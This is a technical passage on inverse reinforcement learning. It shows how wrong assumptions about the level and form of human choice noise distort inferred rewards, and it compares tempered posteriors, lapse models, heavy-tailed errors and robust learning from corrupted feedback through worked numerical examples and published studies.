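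Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2019) give the code for a nearly identical run in their online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. Each day of delay costs 0.1, and R is equally likely to be 0.5 or any whole number from 2 to 8, so that only at 0.5 is the task not worth doing. The prior on β gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 30% to the values 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Applying Bayes' rule to these numbers gives approximately:

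| Observed so far | Probability that R = 0.5 | Mean of R | Probability that β ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 4.4 | 30% |
| Six days of waiting | 97% | 0.6 | 4% |
| Eight days of waiting | 99% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Eight days of waiting, then work | 10% | 4.8 | over 99% |

If Alice cared about the task and had a β of 100, she would put it off on any given day with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. At β = 10, she would wait on about 22% of days, and the probability of eight waits in a row would be about 5 in a million. At β = 1 or below, she would choose almost at random, and that probability would be a few in a thousand. If she instead had a high β and no interest in the task, she would wait every day almost without fail. The learner therefore infers that she chooses precisely and does not care about the task.

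Her work on the ninth day rules out that explanation. If R were 0.5, working so late would lose her 1.3, and the probability that she would do it is about 2 in a million at β = 10 and far lower at higher values of β. Almost all the explanations left have her choosing nearly at random. Random choices carry no information about the reward, so the learner's posterior on R, which had been confidently wrong, returns to roughly the prior, even though many people would recognize her behavior at once.

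Both runs include a second learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward, positive or negative, that is d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 2 and R = 4, working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 to Alice, but working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so she waits. The next morning she makes the same comparison and puts the task off again. On the last day she can't postpone it, and working is still worth slightly more than not working. The second learner never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. With two days left, it gives a last-minute finish a probability of about 0.2, according to the textbook, compared with 0.005 for the learner that models only noise.

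Estimating the noise level does not fix a wrong assumption about the form of the noise. The estimate of β is whatever value makes the behavior least surprising. In Alice's case, that value was first far too high and then far too low. An assistant that had to decide on day six whether to remind her would have acted on the wrong belief, because the correction came later.

Letting the learner estimate the noise level does not help much in the driver example. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1/3, 1 or 3, and the driver again prefers one of the two roads by 1. After ten mornings, the odds that the driver prefers the old road are still about 4,000 to 1. The learner also gives 93% probability to β = 3, because a person who makes the same mistake every day looks very reliable.

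A noise model also treats errors in either direction as equally likely, so the learner can't use it to work out which way to correct. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a paper and then misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, a bias called the planning fallacy, so the student probably meant to finish earlier. But under a noise model, the student could equally well have overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. The learner needs to know about the planning fallacy to choose between these explanations.

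### Good predictions from a wrong reward

A learner can infer a badly wrong reward and still predict behavior well. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A learner that infers the long-term goal would predict every action if it modeled the person's plan perfectly, but small errors in that model could easily bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing between the two learners on accuracy alone may therefore favor the one with the wrong reward.

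The mistake becomes visible if circumstances change, though data from ordinary days would not reveal it. If someone offers the person a shortcut to the goal, the first learner predicts that the person will keep doing boring tasks, and an assistant relying on that learner's inferred reward might withhold the shortcut.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behavior is much richer than this. A student working toward an exam reads particular chapters in a particular order, and a learner whose model includes the exam should predict those details better. They find this reasonable but are not convinced that it will always be enough. They cite language modeling at the time, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure. This precedent shows that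 a more realistic model can predict less accurately than a simpler one, but not how often this would happen in IRL.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small KL divergence between the true and assumed behavior can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They also prove that the expected squared error is at most proportional to the divergence if the true and assumed choice probabilities are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters.

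More varied data would expose the boring-tasks mistake, but not every systematic error. Steinhardt and Evans's other example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior across a wide range of hypothetical situations. They argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data from such situations. This claim is stronger than the usual complaint about misspecified models, and it assumes that Bob's values can differ from what he would do in almost any situation. People who know about addiction accept this easily, but they rely on knowledge that Bob's choices do not provide.

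When behavior is less uniform, a model of the bias can recover some of the lost information. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) simulate a person who eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner without a model of temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, because the person's routes are consistent with passing the donut shop and giving in to temptation. This probability is only slightly better than even, which seems appropriate given only three observations.

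### Giving the evidence less weight

Statisticians have a general remedy for overconfidence that does not require a model of the bias. They raise the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1, before applying Bayes' rule:

P_η(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η × P(R).

This is called a tempered or power posterior. It equals the ordinary posterior at η = 1 and the prior at η = 0. According to *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), an η below 1 can make inference more robust to a wrong model in small to moderate samples.

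Setting η = 1/10 is exactly right when one decision is repeated ten times. It reduces the driver's odds from e^10 to e, and it widens the interval for the woman who decides on lunch once a fortnight by the missing factor of √10. But the right value depends on how many times each decision is repeated. If the driver never reconsiders, η should be 1/20 after twenty mornings, and a learner that keeps it at 1/10 will reach odds of 22,000 to 1 after a hundred. The discount also weakens good evidence, so if the woman actually decided afresh every day, a learner with η = 1/10 would need ten times as many lunches to reach the same certainty as one with η = 1.

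A single η also applies to every part of the reward. Suppose the woman chooses her lunch once a fortnight but decides every evening whether to walk home. The right η is 1/10 for her lunches and 1 for her walks. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) states more generally that one value of η usually cannot give the correct uncertainty for all the parameters at once.

Tempering resembles lowering β̂, and for the driver's two candidates the results are identical, since η = 1/10 with β̂ = 1 and η = 1 with β̂ = 1/10 both give odds of e. The general formulas differ in the denominator. For one choice of option a, they are

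- tempering: exp(ηβ̂Q(a)) / (Σ_b exp(β̂Q(b)))^η
- lowering β̂ by the factor η: exp(ηβ̂Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(ηβ̂Q(b))

Tempering changes how much each choice counts without changing each candidate's predictions, while lowering β̂ does change them. In the example of the fortnightly lunches, if the preference can take any value, tempering with η = 1/10 leaves the estimate at the correct value of 1. Lowering β̂ to 1/10 raises the estimate to 10. The interval widens by the same factor, so it is still too narrow relative to the estimate.

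In other cases, lowering β̂ works better than tempering. When the learner in the previous section assumed β̂ = 3, seven picks of A in ten gave odds of 13 to 1 for indifference. Tempering with η = 1/2 reduces these odds to 3.6 to 1. Lowering β̂ to 1 makes them favor the true preference, which tempering cannot do with any positive η. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes the same limitation for large samples, in which tempering with a fixed η rescales the posterior's variance without changing its mean.

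Tempering can do more when the posterior has not concentrated at all. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple regression problem where this happens. In one version, about half the data points scatter around a flat line and the rest sit at a single point on it, while the model assumes equal noise everywhere. Of the candidate curves, the flat line is the closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. Yet as data accumulate, ordinary Bayesian inference moves toward increasingly complicated curves that predict badly. They trace this to what they call hypercompression, in which a mixture of bad curves can score better on log-likelihood than the best single curve.

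Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. It goes through the observations in order and finds the η at which candidates drawn from the posterior so far best predict the next observation. In a run with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat line. In the longer first version of the paper, from 2014, they also tried to learn η by ordinary Bayesian inference, but this did not reduce η nearly enough. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that other ways of choosing η serve different goals.

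SafeBayes would not help with the driver. It lowers η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and here the posterior concentrates quickly on a preference for the old road, which then predicts every following morning well. In the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen confirm that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can fix some problems of misspecification. To choose the right η for the driver, the learner would have to know how many times she really decided, but it can't tell this from her behavior because ten mornings of habit look exactly like ten mornings of a strong preference.

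## Rare large errors and the tails of the noise model

The driver who keeps to the old road loses a little every morning. Other errors happen once and are large, meaning that they lose a lot of reward, as when someone presses the wrong button on a restaurant's ordering screen. How such an error affects the inferred reward depends on the tail of the learner's noise model, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to very large errors. In a light-tailed model these probabilities fall quickly as the errors get larger, while in a heavy-tailed model they fall slowly or level off.

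### A mistake that costs 20 units

Suppose a person chooses the worse of two options. The table gives the log-probability of that choice, in nats, under four noise models.

| Noise model | Mistake costs 2 | Mistake costs 20 | Mistake costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | −3.8 | −204 | −805 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | −2.1 | −20 | −40 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | −1.9 | −4.1 | −4.8 |
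| Boltzmann, β = 1, with 2% lapses | −2.1 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

The Gaussian and Cauchy models add a random error to the difference in value between the options. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. In the last model, the person follows the Boltzmann rule 98% of the time and picks at random the other 2%.

For a mistake that loses 2 units, the four models' log-probabilities differ by less than 2 nats. For one that loses 20, the Cauchy model gives a probability of 1.6% and the lapse model 1%, while the Boltzmann model gives about 2 in a billion. Doubling the loss to 40 makes the log-probability roughly four times as negative under the Gaussian model and twice as negative under the Boltzmann model, but lowers it by only 0.7 under the Cauchy model and leaves it unchanged under the lapse model. The Gaussian model's errors in the table are smaller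 overall than the Boltzmann model's, but this explains only part of the gap between the two. With a standard deviation of 1.8, which matches the Boltzmann model, the Gaussian log-probability of a 20-unit mistake is still −64.

### One slip against 49 ordinary choices

Suppose a man dislikes chilli, and each pepper in a dish lowers his reward by 2 units. On each of 49 days he chooses between a dish with no peppers and a dish with one. He takes the dish with no peppers 43 times, about as often as the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts. On the fiftieth day he presses the wrong button and gets a dish with ten peppers instead of one with none, which lowers his reward by 20.

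A learner compares the true reward with a rival reward under which the person is indifferent to chilli. The rival gives every choice a probability of one half, so the mistaken choice is more probable under the rival than under the true reward. The table shows the evidence in nats, with positive numbers favoring the true reward.

| Noise model | 49 ordinary choices | The slip | Result from even odds |
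|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | +10.3 | −203.2 | Near certainty that he does not mind chilli |
| Boltzmann | +15.7 | −19.3 | 35 to 1 that he does not mind chilli |
| Boltzmann with 2% lapses | +15.7 | −3.9 | 140,000 to 1 that he dislikes it |
| Cauchy | +15.6 | −3.4 | 190,000 to 1 that he dislikes it |

Under the Boltzmann model, the rival reward fits the 49 days of sensible orders worse by 0.32 nats each, or 15.7 in all, but it fits the one wrong button press better by 19.3 nats, so it has the higher likelihood overall. Under the lapse and Cauchy models, the true reward still has the higher likelihood because the slip counts less than 4 nats against it.

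A learner that can consider weaker dislikes makes a less extreme mistake. With β̂ fixed at 1, the slip reduces its best estimate from 1.97 units per pepper to 0.72. If it already knows how much he dislikes chilli and estimates β instead, the slip reduces β̂ from 0.98 to 0.36. Both estimates fall by the same proportion because only the product of β and the reward affects the predictions.

A lower β̂ also weakens inferences unrelated to chilli. Suppose the learner must next infer whether the man prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit or coffee to tea by 1. With β̂ = 0.36, it needs to observe nearly three times as many choices to reach the same confidence as with β̂ = 1. If the learner allows for a 2% lapse rate when it estimates β, it gets β̂ = 1.02 and avoids the problem.

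The size of the effect depends on how fast the log-probability of a mistake falls with each further unit of reward it loses. For a mistake that loses 20 units, this rate is about 20 nats per unit under the Gaussian model, 1 under the Boltzmann model, 0.05 under the Cauchy model and practically zero under the lapse model. With the Boltzmann model, a learner can gain nearly a nat of log-likelihood by making a large mistake look one unit smaller, however large it is. With the heavy-tailed models, it gains almost nothing unless it can remove most of the estimated loss.

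### What psychologists learned about lapses

Researchers who study perception dealt with this problem before IRL researchers did. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two displays contains a faint pattern, and the researcher fits a curve that relates the strength of the pattern to the proportion of correct answers. For a two-choice task, this psychometric function is

P(correct) = ½ + (½ − λ) F(x),

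where x is the strength of the pattern, F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and λ is the proportion of wrong answers that remains even when the pattern is obvious. The slope of F corresponds to β. Many researchers used to fix λ at zero, which assumes that observers never blink or press the wrong key.

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, use a hypothetical observer who completes six blocks of up to 50 trials to show how this assumption can distort a fit. Before the last trial, the fitted slope is 1.045. The observer then blinks, misses a very strong pattern and guesses wrong. That one answer cuts the slope to 0.560 if λ is fixed at zero, but barely changes it, to 1.062, if λ can take any value from 0 to 0.06.

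They chose this example to make the effect large, so they also ran 672,000 simulations with several arrangements of easy and hard trials and with λ between 0 and 0.05. Fixing λ at zero underestimated slopes by as much as 30%. The bias was largest in the arrangements with very easy trials, because a model without lapses predicts almost no errors there. More data did not reduce the bias but narrowed the range of estimates, so the true value often fell outside the 95% interval. When λ was free to vary, the estimates were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. Fixing λ at a small positive value worked only if the true λ was within about 0.01 of that value, and Wichmann had seen fitted values from 0 to 0.05 in a single observer.

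The estimates of the lapse rate λ were poor because lapses are rare and most fall on hard trials, where they look like ordinary errors. This did not matter to Wichmann and Hill, who included λ only to keep lapses from biasing the estimated slope. An IRL learner can often tolerate a poor estimate of λ too, but not if it must decide whether a particular choice was a slip.

### Adding lapses to the Boltzmann model

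The same correction for a choice among n options is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)) + ε/n,

where ε is the lapse rate. In the two-choice perception task, ε is twice λ, because half of all random guesses are right. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, include such a term in their model of how language models choose.

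With n options and a lapse rate of ε, no option can have a probability below ε/n, so one choice can change the log odds between two rewards by at most about log(n/ε). For two options and a lapse rate of 2%, this limit is 4.6 nats. The plain Boltzmann model has no such limit unless the rewards are bounded.

The formula assumes that lapses are independent, but a tired or distracted person may lapse many times in a row. Suppose the man's slip had been five wrong orders during one bad week, each costing 20. With independent lapses at a rate of 2%, those five orders would favor the rival by 19.6 nats, enough to outweigh the 49 ordinary choices. If the model instead includes a 2% chance of entering a distracted period and a 90% chance of staying in it from one choice to the next, the same orders favor the rival by only about 4 nats. *Dynamic noise estimation* develops a method of this kind, which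 looks for periods that random choice explains better than the person's usual policy, so that these periods have little effect on the other estimates.

Lapses may also depend on the values of the options. According to *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, rats' lapses changed when the reward for one action changed, which suggests that the animals were partly testing their options. Treating such choices as random would throw away information about what the animal wants or believes.

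Not every dataset needs a lapse rate. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* models how people learn in a changing environment. Adding a lapse rate to its model worsened the predictive score by 31 points, with a standard error of 43. The model already had an inverse temperature that varied between conditions, which may have accounted for most of the noise.

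### Student-t errors

A lapse model divides choices into normal ones and random ones. Student-t errors allow every degree of reliability in between. For two options, the person adds a random error e to the difference in value, where

e ~ Normal(0, σ²/q) and q ~ χ²_ν / ν.

Each choice has its own q, drawn from a rescaled chi-squared distribution, and a q near zero produces a very large error. The degrees of freedom, ν, control how often this happens. The probability of a mistake with loss Δ falls roughly as 1/Δ^ν when Δ is large. The errors become Gaussian as ν goes to infinity. At ν = 1 they follow the Cauchy distribution, and the probability of a mistake with loss Δ is ½ − arctan(Δ/σ)/π.

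Economists call choice models with t-distributed errors robit models, by analogy with probit models, which have Gaussian errors. In *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors* (2020), Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices among four options, using t-distributed errors with ν = 2, and fitted both kinds of model. The summed squared error of the predicted probabilities was 70.1 for probit and 2.2 for robit. This is the best case for robit, since its assumptions matched the simulation exactly.

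They then fitted both models to 9,658 trips by 4,000 Londoners who had walked, cycled, driven or taken public transport. The robit model has one more parameter than probit and fitted the data better by 196 nats. The estimated ν was 2.2, far from Gaussian. On 1,000 trips by other people, however, robit's advantage was only 6.4 nats. The inferred preferences also changed little. The estimated value of saving an hour of walking, cycling or waiting rose from £32.70 to £37.03, well within the uncertainty of either estimate.

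### Sparse behavior noise

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) models data in which most actions are close to optimal and a few are very bad. It extends Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method by giving each observed action its own reliability α, which replaces β in the Boltzmann formula.

They define α as exp(−u²), where the hidden variable u can be any number. At u = 0, α = 1 and the action is fully reliable. As u moves away from zero, the action becomes increasingly random. The prior on u is a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−b|u|) for some constant b. Its sharp peak at zero means that most actions are probably reliable, while its long tails leave room for a few that are almost random.

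The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current reward estimate to estimate how reliable each action is, giving a low α to actions that look terrible. It then re-estimates the reward, giving less weight to the unreliable actions, and repeats both steps until the reward stops changing. The first step has no exact solution, so Zheng and colleagues rewrite the Laplace distribution as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances and approximate the result by sampling, which usually took fewer than ten rounds.

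The prior on u determines how fast the tail falls. A mistake that loses Δ in reward stops being surprising once α is below about 1/Δ, which requires |u| to exceed √(log Δ). Under the Laplace prior, the probability of this is exp(−b√(log Δ)), which falls more slowly than any power of Δ. A Gaussian prior would also give a heavy tail, but it would fall roughly as a power of Δ, as in the Student-t model.

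Zheng and colleagues compared both priors with the original Bayesian method in simulated grid worlds. They made 10% of the trajectories nearly random by drawing α from a distribution with a mean of 0.1, and drew α for the rest from one with a mean of 0.9. The Laplace version recovered the rewards most accurately. It was also best at detecting the bad trajectories, followed by the Gaussian version. But the bad trajectories had exactly the kind of error that the method assumes, and Zheng and colleagues had tuned the settings carefully, so the test does not show how well the method handles other errors.

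Their second test used more than 3,000 taxi trips on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. About 10% of the training trips were obvious detours or had no passenger. The Laplace version predicted new trips with passengers better than the other methods did. Like Ziebart and colleagues' test in Pittsburgh, this one measured the accuracy of the predictions, not of the inferred rewards.

The method also cannot distinguish random behavior from behavior with a different goal. Drivers of empty taxis choose roads to find a fare, but Zheng and colleagues could treat these trips as noise because they wanted to learn only how drivers carry passengers. If they had wanted to learn what taxi drivers value in general, they would have been wrong to discard this tenth of the data as noise.

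### Wrong labels in comparisons

More recent work applies similar ideas to people's comparisons of two outcomes, where a slip or an act of sabotage reverses the answer. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction δ to the difference in reward for each comparison and charge a penalty of c for each unit of correction. For a given reward, the best correction is

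δ = max{log(1/c − 1) − (reward of preferred outcome − reward of other outcome), 0}.

The correction limits how much a mistake can affect the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann model, the loss from a large mistake grows by nearly 1 nat for each further unit of the mistake's size, whereas here it grows by only c. With c = 0.1, the man's ten-pepper dish adds 2.3 to the loss instead of 20, and the learner correctly concludes that he dislikes chilli. The tail is lighter than in a lapse model because the loss keeps growing with the size of the mistake.

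In simulated robot tasks, the method beat standard reward learning with every kind of wrong label that Bukharin and colleagues tried. They also prove that the learned reward can be about as accurate as with clean data if few labels are wrong. At the penalty used in that theorem, however, each unit of correction is penalized by one nat but always improves the fit by less than that. Every correction is therefore zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood, so the theorem does not show that the corrections help. The theorem also bounds the rewards, which rules out mistakes that lose an extremely large amount of reward.

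Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, make no assumption about which answers are wrong. An adversary sees each answer and may reverse up to C of them over K rounds. Their learner gives less weight to comparisons that involve features of the reward it knows little about, since a false answer would do the most damage there. It sets the weight before it sees the answer. For a learner that cares about average outcomes, the bound on total regret is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

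(d/κ) (√K + C),

where d is the number of reward features and κ is the smallest slope of the choice curve. The harm from false answers grows in proportion to their number. For a learner that cares only about the worst 5% of outcomes, the first term grows by a factor of about 4.5 but the second by a factor of 20, because an adversary can concentrate the false answers on those outcomes.

### When the outlier is the real preference

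If a noise model allows for large errors, the learner can also dismiss the choice that matters most as a mistake. Suppose a woman has always taken the cheapest train. One evening her brother goes into hospital, and she takes a taxi across the country. The taxi is 20 units better than waiting for the morning train if she cares deeply about being with him, and 20 units worse if she does not. Her other trips give no evidence of how much she cares about this, and the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against her caring so deeply.

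With the Boltzmann model and β̂ = 1, one taxi ride changes the odds to about 485,000 to 1 that she prefers the taxi. With a 2% lapse rate, the ride multiplies the odds by only 99, which still leaves them at 10 to 1 that she pressed the wrong button. The Cauchy model leaves the odds at 16 to 1 against a preference for the taxi. The light-tailed Boltzmann model treats the 20 units as strong evidence whether or not the choice was a slip, which is why it is right here and was wrong about the chilli.

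Ni and Lai's weights can cause a similar problem even though they do not depend on the answer. Choices about an ill brother are rare, so the learner's estimate of that part of the reward is uncertain, and it gives those choices less weight.

The London travel data may contain a real example. When Krueger and colleagues let the tails differ between modes of transport, ν was 18.5 for public transport and 1.2 for cycling, both compared with driving. Cycling made up 3.5% of the trips. Some of the surprising cycling trips may be reporting errors, but others may have been made by people who love cycling. The model could not represent such people, because even its most flexible version let individuals differ only in how they felt about travel time and unreliable traffic.

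Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, list Zheng's method among those that correct for one kind of error. They warn that such a method can perform arbitrarily badly if people err in another way.

### Data that can separate slips from preferences

Settling the question requires data beyond the surprising choice itself, such as choices so easy that any reasonable reward gives the same answer. An example is a choice between the same dish at two prices. Psychologists call these catch trials, and errors on them reveal the lapse rate. Without easy trials, the data contain almost no information about the lapse rate, according to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions.

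Even with catch trials, the estimate of the lapse rate is rough. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that a 5% lapse rate lowers the best possible score on a two-choice task only to 97.5%. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16 catch trials and most made no errors on them. A child who lapsed on 10% of trials would still have a 44% chance of a perfect score. The learner also can't tell from a lapse rate whether the taxi was a slip, only how common slips are.

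For that, the learner needs more choices about the brother. If the woman takes a taxi to him a second time, the odds that she cares rise by another factor of 99 under the lapse model, to about 10 to 1. Choices at intermediate prices would be more useful still. A preference has a limit, so she might pay £50 or £200 but not £2,000, whereas random slips would be equally common at every price. Repetition alone can mislead, because someone who misunderstands the ordering screen will make the same mistake every time.

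The number of steps in an action matters too. Pressing a wrong button takes one step, but booking a taxi means entering an address, accepting a price and getting into the car. If each of four steps offers two options and lapses are independent random choices between them, the chance of making all four by accident at a 2% lapse rate is 1 in 100 million. A model that gives the whole trajectory a single reliability, as Zheng and colleagues did in their grid worlds, loses most of this evidence. Once it treats the trip as random, each step has a probability of one half, so the probability of all four is 1 in 16.

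A learner can also look for signs of distraction that do not depend on which option the person picked. According to *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, mice switch between several performance states, which their arousal and movements predict. With similar measurements of a person, a learner could raise the lapse rate for choices made while distracted and leave it low for the rest. But a woman rushing to a hospital would also look unusual on these measures, so the learner might discount the taxi ride when it should treat it as evidence of what she wants.

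## Simulations in which only the noise level is wrong

When errors come from habits and slips, the learner's noise model has the wrong form. To study the effect of a wrong noise level alone, researchers simulate the demonstrator. A program generates choices from a known reward using the Boltzmann model with a known β, and the learner receives only the choices. If the learner also uses the Boltzmann model, β̂ is the only part of its noise model that can be wrong. The researchers know the true reward, so they can measure the regret directly.

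If the program draws the true rewards from the learner's own prior and the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly, no β̂ can do better on average than the true β. With β̂ = β the learner has the correct posterior, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning for the average reward under the correct posterior loses the least reward on average. Such a simulation can therefore show only how much reward the learner loses when β̂ is wrong. It can't show how noisy people are, or whether the Boltzmann model describes them at all.

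### Five pieces of feedback in a gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each color a number, and the four numbers form a vector of length 1. They represented the possible vectors by 1,000 points, few enough for the learner to compute the posterior probability of each one. Because the length is fixed, the learner can't compensate for a wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward.

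The simulated person gave one of three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers across the grid from a given tile. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes. In an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned route and chooses the step at which to end it. The probability of choosing a given step is proportional to exp(β × the reward collected up to that step). The learner received five pieces of feedback of one kind, about randomly selected starting tiles or routes, and planned using the average reward under its posterior. Ghosal and colleagues scaled regret so that 0 matches planning with the true reward and 1 matches a random policy.

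The simulations included three learners. One assumed β̂ = 1, one was given the true β, and one estimated β from 20 earlier pieces of feedback about known rewards. When the person was very noisy, the learner with β̂ = 1 had much higher regret than the learner given the true β. The learner that estimated β did about as well as the one given the true value, because its average error in β was only 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. When the true β was above 1, so that β̂ = 1 was too low, all three learners had similar regret. These averages cover ten random rewards with two random seeds.

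One comparison shows why the two errors had such different effects. Suppose the total rewards of two routes differ by 5, which is possible when each route crosses many tiles. A person with β = 0.1 picks the better route only 62% of the time, so there is a 91% chance of at least one wrong answer in five such comparisons. The learner with β̂ = 1 assigns a wrong answer a probability of only about 1 in 150, so when one occurs, its estimate shifts toward rewards that would make that answer right. A person with β = 10 practically never gets this comparison wrong, so the same learner's predicted accuracy of 99.3% is nearly correct.

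The default of 1 is therefore not very low for this grid. With β̂ = 0.01, the learner would give the better route only a 51% chance of being chosen and would learn almost nothing from five answers. Ghosal and colleagues' finding that underestimation did little harm does not extend to values that low.

Their design also ties the direction of the error to the quality of the feedback. With β̂ fixed at 1, the learner overestimates β only when the person is noisy and underestimates it only when the person is reliable. A poor interpretation can do more harm when the answers are reliable. Comparing each result with the result of a learner that knew β removes part of this difference, but a cleaner test would try several values of β̂ on the same person.

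### Four demonstrators and four assumptions

For their sensitivity test, Bajgar and colleagues chose four values of β that produced behavior ranging from random to optimal in gridworlds. They then trained a learner assuming each value on each demonstrator, so the assumed value, β̂, was correct in four of the 16 combinations. They repeated the test with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

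With few demonstrations, the learner did best when β̂ was below the true β. With more demonstrations, β̂ explained more of the variation in the results. Bajgar and colleagues concluded that slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it.

They attribute part of the pattern to regularization, which keeps an estimate from fitting the noise in a small sample. Their learner estimates rewards that make the demonstrated actions probable but stay close to the prior. Lowering β̂ gives the demonstrations less weight relative to the prior, because each choice can then shift the inference less.

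The lunch example shows how this effect depends on the amount of data. Suppose the woman again prefers lunch A to lunch B by 1 and has a β of 1. The learner's prior for the strength of her preference is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its most probable values for that strength are:

| β̂ | After one pick of A | After 73 picks of A in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
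| 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

After one pick, the learner with the lowest β̂ stays closest to the prior. If that pick is a mistake, which happens 27% of the time, the estimates are −0.16, −0.40 and −0.52, and the lowest β̂ gives the smallest error. After a hundred picks, the data outweigh the prior, and the learner with β̂ = 1/3 exaggerates the preference, as it would without a prior.

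Bajgar and colleagues' method approximates the posterior with normal distributions, and a β̂ below the true value may have done best because it offset errors in that approximation. Regularization alone does not explain the result, because the prior already regularizes by the right amount if it matches the distribution of true rewards, and in these gridworlds it matched closely. With exact inference, the true β would then give the lowest regret on average.

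They also measured how much less probability the learner gave to the best action than the demonstrator did, rather than measuring regret. This measure depends on β̂ directly as well as through the inferred reward. For the same inferred reward, a higher β̂ raises the probability of the best action without changing which action is best. The test is therefore evidence about one method's predictions, and it only weakly supports the advice to set β̂ below a known β.

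### How much loss the learner expects

A learner can use its posterior over rewards to estimate how badly its policy might do. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample many rewards from it, compute the policy's regret under each, and report roughly the 95th percentile as an upper limit. A hospital robot, for example, could ask for more demonstrations until this limit is low enough.

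Brown and Niekum tested the limit on regret in 200 random gridworlds with a demonstrator that took the best action 80% of the time and a random action 20% of the time. With β̂ above 1 and up to 10, the limit was rarely below the true regret and was much tighter than a worst-case calculation. With β̂ = 50, it was tighter still but often too low. They note that earlier papers used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations.

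This demonstrator had lapses, so the assumed form of the noise was wrong too. With four possible moves, it made each wrong move about 5% of the time, however much reward the move lost. At β̂ = 50, the model assigns a move that loses 0.2 a probability of less than 1 in 20,000. The result shows that a high β̂ can make a safety limit fail, but some of the failures may come from the wrong form of the noise.

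### Choosing what to ask next

So far the feedback was the same whatever the learner assumed. A learner that chooses its own questions also uses β̂ to predict which question will teach it the most. The usual measure is information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. For a question x with possible answers c, it equals

gain(x) = E[log(P(c | R, x) / P(c | x))],

where the average runs over the rewards R that the learner still considers possible and over the answers each would produce. P(c | x) is the learner's overall prediction before it hears the answer. Both probabilities depend on β̂.

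Suppose a canteen serves 20 dishes. A woman likes one of them better than the rest by 1 unit and is indifferent among the other 19. The learner knows that her favorite is one of four dishes, all equally likely. It can let her choose from the whole menu, which resembles a demonstration, or offer her two of the four dishes, which is a comparison. The information gains, in nats, are:

| β | Whole menu | Two of the four dishes |
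|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

She picks her favorite from the whole menu 89% of the time at β = 5, but only about one time in eight at β = 1. At β = 1, 74% of her choices are among the 16 dishes that reveal nothing about which of the four she prefers. The comparison leaves out those 16 dishes, so when she is noisy, her answer is more informative than a choice from the whole menu. But half the time neither dish in the comparison is her favorite, and her answer is random.

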